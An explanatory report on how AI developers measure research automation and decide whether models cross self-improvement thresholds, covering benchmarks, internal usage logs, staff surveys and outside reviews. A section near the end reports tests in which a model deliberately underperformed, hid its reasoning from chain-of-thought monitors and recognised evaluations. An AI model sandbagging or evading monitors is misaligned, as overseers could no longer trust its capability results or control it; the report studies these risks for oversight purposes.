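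Research without such a score carries another risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the reviewers caught the errors after spending months on the same questions. A researcher who gives an agent a new question won't have that advantage.

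### Passing the tests and satisfying a colleague

Even a clear score can leave out things that colleagues care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified, the test built from real software issues. METR paid four people who maintain three of the projects to review 296 code changes written by five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

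Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect result, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some had poor style or broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

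METR assumed that reviewers would also reject any change that failed the automatic tests. In a small check, it found that the tests wrongly rejected a valid change in only one of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests that faulty tests are more common. If OpenAI is right, the true gap is somewhat smaller. METR also doesn't rule out that the models could do better, since they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

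The human-written changes in this sample averaged only about 17 lines, and a multi-day project has many more places where work can pass a test and still be unsuitable. METR's earlier comparison used changes averaging more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

### Few projects and expensive judges

Whole-project tests reveal behavior that short tests miss, such as whether an agent gives up too early, spends its budget sensibly or changes course after criticism. But each result is so expensive that there are very few of them. Two rejections are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, since an agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The reviews and logs are more informative than the number of rejections, because the same faults appeared in every run.

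Metric-based tests are easier to scale up. *FML-bench* (2026), for example, has 18 tasks in which an agent improves an existing method over up to 100 experiments, which can take a few days. Rubrics take longer to prepare, and each one in PaperBench took several weeks to write with an author of the paper. Running o1 on all 20 papers cost about $8,000 before grading. An AI judge graded a submission for about $66, a task that would have taken a human expert tens of hours, but it disagreed with human graders on about one requirement in six.

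A good AI judge also doesn't make up for a rubric that checks for the wrong things. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which evaluates agents on open scientific problems, tests for this by collecting experts' criticisms of the agents' work. It measures how many of those criticisms the rubrics cover and, for the covered ones, how often the automatic verdict agrees with the expert. A judge could agree with the experts on every covered criticism and still miss a project's worst fault because the rubric leaves it out.

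Human experts disagree too. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. The agents' papers scored 1 and 2 out of 6, low enough that another reviewer would probably also have rejected them. But reviewers' decisions will become less reliable as agents' papers get closer to the acceptance threshold.

To use a project test for the High threshold, a company would also need to know how a strong mid-career engineer does on the same project with the same time and budget. PaperBench has a human comparison for a few papers, though with people from universities rather than AI companies, and Kirgis and colleagues have none. Their two rejections can't show that a model falls short of a research engineer, because many good engineers couldn't write a publishable paper on someone else's question in six days either.

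## Measuring what agents do inside the laboratories

OpenAI's High threshold concerns a model's effect on the researchers who use it, so a test in which an agent works alone gives only indirect evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks have this limitation and argues that only direct evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up their research. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some of that evidence, mostly logs of how much their agents run, ratings of the agents' work and surveys of staff. METR has also timed programmers working with and without AI. This method is slower and more expensive, but it doesn't depend on opinions about how much the AI helped.

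### Agent hours, spending and experiments

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. Running time is a poor guide to how much useful work agents do, even though 3.1 workdays may sound like three extra researchers, as Jungco notes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026).

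At 3.1 workdays, agents run for 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person works. If agents work five times as fast as people, but half their running time goes on failed attempts and researchers discard half of the remaining work, the agents would supply 31 hours of useful work (24.8 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.5), or nearly four extra engineers per person. If they were no faster than people and only a fifth of their time produced anything useful, they would supply about five hours, or less than one extra engineer. The same log could therefore come from a company well past the High threshold or from one that hasn't reached it.

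Some kinds of work also involve far more running time than others. If waiting time counts toward the total, an agent that watched the engineer's ablations overnight might log ten hours for a few minutes of thought. An agent that suspected the restarts and confirmed its suspicion within an hour would add little to the total, though it would have saved her two days.

OpenAI's researchers use agents unevenly. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. In a group of 100 researchers, the ten heaviest users would then account for at least $70,000 a day, and the fifty lightest for about $30,000 at most. If High requires every researcher to gain an engineer's worth of help, an average of 3.1 workdays doesn't establish that, because many could gain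 much less. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, some of whom may have little use for a coding agent.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Running more experiments also doesn't necessarily mean learning more. The engineer with the restart bug found the cause with one small run after learning nothing from a batch of ablations, but the batch would have counted for more on this measure.

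The total computing that a company uses is even less informative. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments, and within a week the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models, the company's newest, fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved enough work to other models to offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed.

OpenAI's most persuasive evidence in this group, though modest, is that researchers are posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help. As far as OpenAI knows, they haven't taken those questions to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments also saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Better infrastructure could explain part of this, but troubleshooting is a large part of a research engineer's job,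 and agents seem to be doing it well enough that researchers ask colleagues for help less often.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also uses an AI agent to classify its researchers' sessions by whether the coding agent succeeded. It groups the tasks by how long each would probably have taken a person. Between January and July 2026, success rates generally rose in several of these groups.

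The classifier can't always determine whether a task succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out the unclear cases. These are probably harder than average, because a task with an obvious right answer is easier both to do and to check. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have clear outcomes, and the agent succeeds at 60% of those but only 30% of the unclear ones. The published success rate would be 60%, and the true rate 48%.

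Over the latest six months, researchers also had to intervene at least once, by correcting or redirecting the agent, in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. If an agent succeeded at half of such tasks, it would complete fewer than a quarter of them without help. Some interventions demand more of the researcher than others. Answering a question about which dataset to use takes a minute, and a new hire would ask it too. Noticing that the agent has spent three hours on the wrong problem takes much more attention, because the researcher has to follow the work closely enough to see it. Each counts as one intervention, so measuring the researcher's time would be more useful for judging whether the model is a good assistant.

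Naam read the same charts much less favourably in September, concluding that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks had stayed at around 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's cleaner tasks was already about 4 hours, 16 times as long.

Naam and OpenAI could both be right. If success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rises from 20% to 40% while success on half-hour tasks stays just below 80%, agents have improved a lot but their 80% horizon hasn't moved. For a researcher who wants to hand over work without checking on it, the unchanged horizon matters more.

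A flat horizon could also come from researchers giving agents harder work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten routine half-hour tasks in January and it completes eight. By July it completes all ten, so she adds ten harder half-hour tasks that she would previously have done herself, and it completes six of those. Its success rate is still 80% (16 out of 20), even though it has become much more useful. OpenAI reports that researchers are delegating more high-level and longer work. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could rerun a fixed sample of January's tasks on each new model.

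### The automated research intern

In the same document, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition therefore deserves a close reading, and it is much less demanding than the High threshold.

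| | Automated research intern | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Well-defined | Whatever a strong mid-career research engineer would take on |
| Length of task | Includes some that take a few days | Not stated, though such an engineer regularly works for days on one problem |
| Human involvement | Works under human direction | Assists a researcher, with no stated limit on supervision |
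| How reliable | Not stated | Reliable enough to equal the engineer's impact |
| Who must benefit | Not stated | Every OpenAI researcher |

The largest difference is in how well defined the work is. Once the engineer suspected that the restarts were causing the gap, she could have asked an intern to interrupt a small run several times and report whether the gap appeared, which is a well-defined task. On Monday, she had to decide whether a slight difference between two curves meant anything, and nobody could have defined that task as clearly in advance.

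The definition also doesn't say how often the system must succeed. A system that finished one three-day task in five could arguably "carry out" such tasks, but a researcher would soon stop using it for them. OpenAI's figure for interventions covers tasks of up to eight hours, or one working day. Agents that need help on more than half of their successes at that length will probably need more help on a three-day task.

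OpenAI appears to consider the intern a lower bar. It made the announcement in the same week it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated below High for self-improvement. It also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up. The claim is believable if it means that the system can do parts of a research engineer's job once someone else has worked out what those parts are.

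### How much of the research Claude leads

The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's research and development that AI does at each level of automation. The levels resemble Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, Claude "leads" a task, meaning that it does most of the work under a person's supervision. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, report that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

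This is a better measure than running time because it concerns the work that gets done. But the share of tasks above a cut-off can rise very fast without a large change in ability. If a quarter of Anthropic's tasks were just below level 4 in February, a slightly better model could have raised them all to level 4. The average level of automation would then have risen by at most a quarter of a level, even though the reported share rose from almost nothing to 26%.

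The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of how much the 26% could speed up research. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. The remaining work would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Time spent supervising Claude would reduce that speedup. If people at Anthropic are several times as productive as they would be without AI, most of the gain must come from tasks where Claude helps but doesn't lead. This agrees with what the staff told METR. According to The Indian Express's summary, they said that humans remain in control and use the models mainly as research assistants.

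Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The date depends a lot on the shape of the curve. Between February and August the share rose by about 25 percentage points. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass 50% in February 2027 and reach 100% about a year later. On an S-shaped curve, it would pass 50% much sooner, then slow down as only the hardest tasks remained. The February and August figures alone fit either curve, and the last few tasks might take years to automate.

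The ratings also come from Claude models. An AI rater can read far more sessions than a person could, but it may share the blind spots of the model it rates. If an agent had stopped after the engineer's clean ablations and reported that the gap was noise, a rater convinced by that report would have recorded the task as one that Claude led successfully. Changing the rater could also distort the results, since a more generous version would make automation appear to increase even if nothing had changed. Anthropic could check for both problems by having its staff rate a random sample of sessions without seeing Claude's ratings, and by having a single version of Claude rate every month's work.

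Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgement with its researchers'. According to gentic.news, the company looked at points in research sessions where someone had to choose the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice in 51% of cases in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% in April 2026. This comparison comes closer than any coding test to measuring the judgement that mattered in the restart bug example. But some steps in a project matter more than others. A model could beat the engineer on most of the dozens of routine choices she made that week and still miss the important one, her decision on Tuesday morning to distrust a clean result.

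The share of code that Claude writes is the least informative of these figures because, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's work by the time the share reached 80%.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has asked its own researchers whether a new model could replace a junior colleague. This is a sensible question to put to them, since they know the job and have used the model on real work. But the company has asked only small groups and has changed the question between system cards:

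| Model | People asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Could it fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job? | None thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with better scaffolding and tools? | None thought so |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Is it already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer? | One thought so, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months |

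With so few people surveyed, "none" is limited evidence about Anthropic's researchers as a whole. If 15% of them believed that Opus 4.5 could do the job, a random group of 18 would include nobody who thought so about 5% of the time. The increase from none in 16 to one in 18 could easily be chance. The groups also weren't random. The first consisted mainly of the company's heaviest users of its coding agent, who know the model's abilities best but may also be the most enthusiastic about it.

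The change of wording also matters, because asking about a model as it is today tests whether it has crossed a threshold, while asking about the next three months tests whether it is about to. Anthropic also expected the Mythos numbers to fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions. The counts of zero for Opus 4.6 and one for Mythos Preview therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Discussing answers can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also push people towards the answer their employer expects.

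Anthropic also surveys people on how much more productive they feel, and their answers have risen steeply. One system card reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 among heavy users, according to wunan, a LessWrong user. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was about 4 times with Mythos Preview. By October, the figure was about 12 times in informal polls on the messaging service Slack. The three groups differ, so the trend is less certain than it looks. People excited about a new model are also probably more likely to answer a poll about it.

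An average can also exaggerate what a team gains. Suppose five engineers report uplifts of 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 8. The mean is 3.2 and the median is 2. If each engineer's share of the work used to take the same time, the team now finishes all of it 2.3 times as fast, because the engineer with the eightfold gain saves time on only a fifth of the work. Infobae notes that METR distinguished more broadly between individual gains and an acceleration of the whole company.

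The word "productive" causes a larger problem. Suppose an engineer's agents make twenty charts in a day, which would have taken her three days by hand. If asked how long the day's output would have taken without AI, she can truthfully say three days, which makes her look three times as productive. But without AI she would have made only the two charts she needed. It would be better to ask how much later the project would have finished without AI, though few people could answer accurately.

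### Timing people at work

The best evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Randomisation matters because developers who choose for themselves tend to use AI where they expect it to help, which makes it look more useful than it would be on an average task.

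| | Time per task with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 24% less |
| What they believed afterwards | 20% less |
| What METR measured | 19% more |

On a task that would take ten hours without AI, the developers thought they took eight hours with it, but on average they took almost twelve. They didn't notice the slowdown even after weeks of taking part, possibly because waiting for an AI and correcting its work takes less effort than writing code, so the time seems to pass faster.

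The 19% slowdown is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models, and they worked on code they knew extremely well, where an assistant helps least. METR (2026) reported data from a second experiment suggesting that AI had become more helpful. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for newly recruited developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

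METR considered these results unreliable because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them but make no difference to the other six. AI would save her two hours out of ten. If she holds back those four, the experiment will find no saving. So the true speed-up was probably larger than METR measured, and the problem will get worse as AI becomes more useful.

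The first trial's most lasting result is the gap between how fast developers felt they were working and the speed METR measured. METR cited its earlier research on this difficulty when it reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The developers felt 1.25 times as fast with AI (1 ÷ 0.8) but worked at 0.84 times their normal speed (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold uplift to about 2.7 and its twelvefold uplift to about 8. The error need not be the same with newer models and different people, and someone supervising ten agents may judge their own output less accurately than someone using one. But a reported uplift of 12 would mean no uplift only if the error were much larger than in 2025.

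A company could run a better experiment on its own staff by randomly assigning researchers the newest model or the previous one for each project. They might accept this, though few would agree to work without AI for a month. The experiment would measure what each new model adds, and the company could multiply the gains together. If five successive models each made projects 1.3 times as fast, the total speedup would be about 3.7 times. Errors would multiply too, and the kind of work would change, so the total would be only a rough comparison with 2024, but it would be better evidence than people's memories of how they worked two years ago.

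### What outsiders get to see

Nearly all these records remain inside the companies. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) presented an October report as a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic pursue self-improving AI. METR got a much closer look during its 11 weeks at Anthropic. thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which included surveys by team, the amount of code that research groups wrote, spending on agents over time, and records crediting progress to particular staff members. METR also interviewed about 15 people.

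Several kinds of evidence are useful because their weaknesses differ. A rise in agent spending might reflect waste, and a rise in reported uplift might reflect enthusiasm, but neither waste nor enthusiasm would make new models score better. If spending, reported uplift and model scores all rise together, it is more likely that agents are speeding up research. The size of the speedup would still be uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At the low end, agents could be doing a great deal of work with little effect on the pace of progress.

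A company's public summary can also make its private evidence sound clearer than it is. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

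## Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Test scores, time horizons, logs and staff surveys rarely all support the same conclusion, so someone has to weigh them and decide. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, an employee of the company that built the model makes that decision.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the staff who run the evaluations report to the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the group can conclude that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" to gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as a study with human experts. The group then makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership decides, so the group can't stop a release that the chief executive wants. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

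Anthropic's chief executive and its designated safety officer decide whether its threshold has been crossed. One of the conditions concerns the pace of progress rather than a particular model's skill, so their decision can change even when the company hasn't released a new model.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a critical capability level. After an alert, the company assesses the model further and draws up a response, which internal councils review. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level gives the company time to prepare, provided that the tests measure the right skill. If they contain only short tasks, a model could become reliable on tasks that take several days without triggering a new alert.

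### The verdicts so far

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra "does not reach our High threshold" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes the results of five tests but compares only one, on research debugging, with a pass mark. On the others, it reports that Astra performs strongly or beats GPT-5.6 Sol, which could be true of a model on either side of the threshold. An appendix on two smaller models places Astra's debugging result below "the Critical threshold", which is probably a mistake, since the main text refers to High.

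| Date | Model | Verdict on AI research | Evidence the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Below High | Good at well-specified coding, poor at more open-ended tasks |
| March 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.4 Thinking | Below High | Scores too low for a "performant mid-career research engineer" |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Below High | A new suite of five tests |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Below High | 78.05% on research debugging, below an unpublished mark |
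| 22 September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Below High | Slightly lower debugging scores than their predecessors |
| November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | High | One group of evaluations for High, others for information only |
| February 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4 | Assessments that Anthropic called subjective |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models in general | Below the acceleration threshold | Research significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
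| September 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Below the acceleration threshold | No sustained twofold acceleration due to AI |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's current and expected models | Threshold met | Overall rate of progress and forecasts for future models |
| February 2026 | Google DeepMind Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below both levels | Average score on research engineering below the alert threshold |

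OpenAI's published reasons for rating its models below High narrowed over time. In April 2025, o3 did badly on open-ended work in general. By September 2026, the only shortfall OpenAI reported against a pass mark was in finding and fixing bugs.

OpenAI defines High by a model's impact on its researchers, but none of the reasons it gave up to September refers to how much they were getting done. OpenAI had figures on this and published them within days of the Astra card, when it announced its research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises the announcement. The figures could have shown how close the company already was to High with earlier models, though not what Astra would add once every researcher had it.

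### When the evidence is unclear

Suppose a judge thinks there is a chance p that a model has crossed a threshold. Wrongly clearing the model does harm M, and wrongly restricting it costs F. Restricting it is the better choice whenever

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should restrict the model whenever the chance that it has crossed the line is above 1/11, or about 9%. A false alarm about self-improvement would do OpenAI little harm, so by this reasoning OpenAI should rate a model High in that category even on fairly weak evidence.

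OpenAI does this in biology, where it accepts that laboratory studies might later overturn Astra's High rating. It also treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High, although each model's listed scores pass only two of the four tests. Counting refusals as correct answers might raise those scores.

OpenAI was also cautious in cybersecurity. Before it had finished testing Astra, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. OpenAI confirmed the rating 25 days later, after gathering more evidence.

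The evidence for that rating included tests much closer to real work than any in the self-improvement suite. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Security experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests, but OpenAI still rated the model Critical.

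OpenAI could test research skill the same way, by giving an agent a real research problem and several days to work on it while researchers watch without helping. The researchers would have to check the result as carefully as the security experts did, because Astra's first success turned out to be on an easier target than intended.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was below High in self-improvement, rather than taking the precautionary route of saying that it couldn't rule out High. It did so even though it describes its evaluation results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

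There are two reasonable defences of this. Astra may have fallen so far short of the pass mark that there was little doubt to resolve. And if a company rates models High on slight evidence, the rating no longer marks an important change. The second defence has some merit, but a separate label for precautionary ratings would solve this.

OpenAI could support the first defence by publishing the mark, as it does in biology. Several of its biology marks come from testing people. For one set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, 12 experts with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI set the mark at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. If a dozen mid-career research engineers tried the 41 debugging problems under the same conditions as the model, OpenAI could use their scores to set a mark that matched the wording of High.

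Anthropic's verdict in August probably depended on a change in its burden of proof. Its older policies required it to show that a model was well below a threshold, so its private estimate of a speed-up just below 2 would have counted as a crossing. Anthropic no longer has to show this, so it concluded from that estimate that the model had not crossed the threshold.

In its report of 5 November, METR estimated the speed-up at about 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi. Anthropic came to the same conclusion in its prospectus five days later. METR may not have changed the company's mind, since McCandlish had already promised a separate analysis of Anthropic's position under its policy, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

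### What outside reviewers can check

METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations, but AI companies give it the access and free use of models that its work requires, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company unhappy with a review could therefore refuse access next time. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about parts of the Anthropic assessment. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal because Anthropic removed so much of the reasoning.

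Outside review can cover a whole company instead of one model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies first approved what the public report could disclose, which limits what the public can learn. METR designed the reviews to happen at regular intervals rather than at product launches, which suits a danger that begins before release.

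Outside groups have scrutinised OpenAI's models less for self-improvement than for the company's other two categories. The Astra card includes outside assessments of biology by the non-profit SecureBio and of cybersecurity by Irregular, but none of self-improvement. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to its own. For GPT-5, the independent evaluations included tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods. METR later judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That is relevant to the Critical threshold, but a model that can't fully automate research could still be as useful as a good engineer.

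The assessors now embedded at OpenAI come from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's published rules for them cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. These arrangements should give outsiders a better view of the evidence, but OpenAI's leadership still decides the rating.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A capability test measures what a model can do only if the model tries to do well. To find out whether Astra could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without getting caught, OpenAI instructed it to do so on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge and on Monorepo-Bench, the coding test from OpenAI's old self-improvement suite. Another AI system, the monitor, then checked Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) for signs of deliberate failure.

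Astra's accuracy on the questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's also fell. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On Monorepo-Bench, the monitor caught none of Astra's, and the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also had access to the model's actions, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

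If Astra had held back by the same 15.9 percentage points on research debugging, its true score would have been about 94% (38 or 39 of the 41 bugs, instead of 32), which might have put it above the threshold for High. There is no evidence that Astra did this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules.

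Still, Astra sometimes hides its reasoning without being instructed to. In another test, OpenAI told it to break into a decoy system. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra had no information about the monitoring, but far fewer when it did. Some attacks had no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack, because breaking into a system looks wrong whatever the model writes. In the sandbagging tests, however, information about the monitor alone did not lead Astra to hide its reasoning.

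Sandbagging leaves less evidence than a break-in because a deliberate error can look exactly like an honest one. In the restart bug example, an agent hiding its ability could stop after the clean ablations and report that the gap was noise, and a mediocre agent working at full ability might report the same thing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found abilities in Astra that could help it avoid monitoring. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also had limited time and did not test whether Astra evades monitors. When OpenAI asked Astra to solve complex maths problems secretly while writing code, a monitor that could see everything always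 noticed. This is reassuring about harder hidden work, but deciding to give a wrong answer takes much less reasoning than solving a hard maths problem.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI simulated how its new models would handle more than 50,000 coding tasks that its staff had given earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 8.83% of cases, GPT-6 Sol's in 4.76% and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.56%, compared with 0.75% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task on which any of the three models showed such awareness, GPT-6 Sol still had about 37% fewer serious signs of misbehaviour than its predecessor, almost the same improvement as with those tasks included. Its better behaviour didn't seem to depend on recognising the test. But this check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and Astra is unusually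 good at controlling what it writes.

A developer can make sandbagging harder by training the model on similar tasks before testing it, which rewards success and may bring out hidden ability. It can also compare test results with everyday work. If a model regularly fixes bugs for researchers that it fails to fix in tests, either the tests are flawed or the model is sandbagging. A model could evade this check by doing poor work everywhere. It then wouldn't have the impact on researchers that defines the High threshold, but it could still have the skill and use it later.

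### One invented model, three verdicts

Suppose a company's model, Juniper, passes every test in the company's suite and has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours. Researchers have to correct it during more than half of the day-long tasks it completes. After three months of internal use, it leads a quarter of the company's research tasks.

Under OpenAI's wording, the answer depends mainly on how much Juniper helps each researcher. Suppose a researcher's work used to take 100 hours. Juniper now leads 25 hours' worth of it, and supervising that part takes her 5 hours. If a good engineer would raise her output by half, the two of them would finish the same work in about 67 hours. To match that, Juniper would have to speed up the remaining 75 hours of work by a factor of about 1.2. If the engineer would double her output, the factor would be about 1.7. Even an assistant that needs frequent correction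 could plausibly reach 1.2.

Juniper looks less likely to qualify as High if the rating requires an engineer's skill. With a 16-hour horizon, it would finish a well-defined three-day job only 35 to 44% of the time, depending on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A strong engineer would probably do better and need less correction. Juniper therefore plausibly qualifies as High for its impact but not for its skill. If OpenAI resolved this doubt as it does in biology, it would rate Juniper High.

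Anthropic would probably put Juniper below its threshold. A model that leads a quarter of research tasks can't replace the whole research staff. Even if Juniper doubled research labour, AI capability would grow only about 14 to 20% faster under the assumptions used earlier, far short of twice as fast. Anthropic's models were leading 26% of its research in August, when the company judged the threshold unmet. But Anthropic could still declare the threshold met if it measured a much steeper trend in capabilities or expected one from Juniper's successors.

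At Google DeepMind, such high scores would probably trigger an alert. But its acceleration level requires AI progress to have already sped up substantially, and a gain of 14 to 20% might not be enough. Juniper also needs too much correction to fully automate most teams' work, though it might come close on a team that does mostly routine tasks.

| Developer | Likely verdict on Juniper | What would change it |
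|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High if impact counts, below High if skill does | Much less correction, or a longer horizon |
| Anthropic | Threshold not met | Capabilities growing twice as fast, or a forecast that they will |
| Google DeepMind | An alert, but neither level reached | A substantial speed-up that has already happened |

A reader who saw only the three verdicts might think OpenAI had the most dangerous model, even though all three companies had judged the same one. The verdict would also depend on when the judge made it. Before anyone at the company had used Juniper, the judge would have only the test scores and the time horizon. How much correction Juniper needs and what share of tasks it leads would become clear only after researchers had been using it.

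### Proposals for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits for how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, and the limits could move as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to define the limits. To pass the first limit, developers would have to show that they could monitor their models well enough. The proposal doesn't give a number for either measure.

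Perplexity comes from the probability that a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a text:

perplexity = 2^(average of log₂(1/p))

Here p is that probability. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI has published its own scores over time to encourage others to use the measure.

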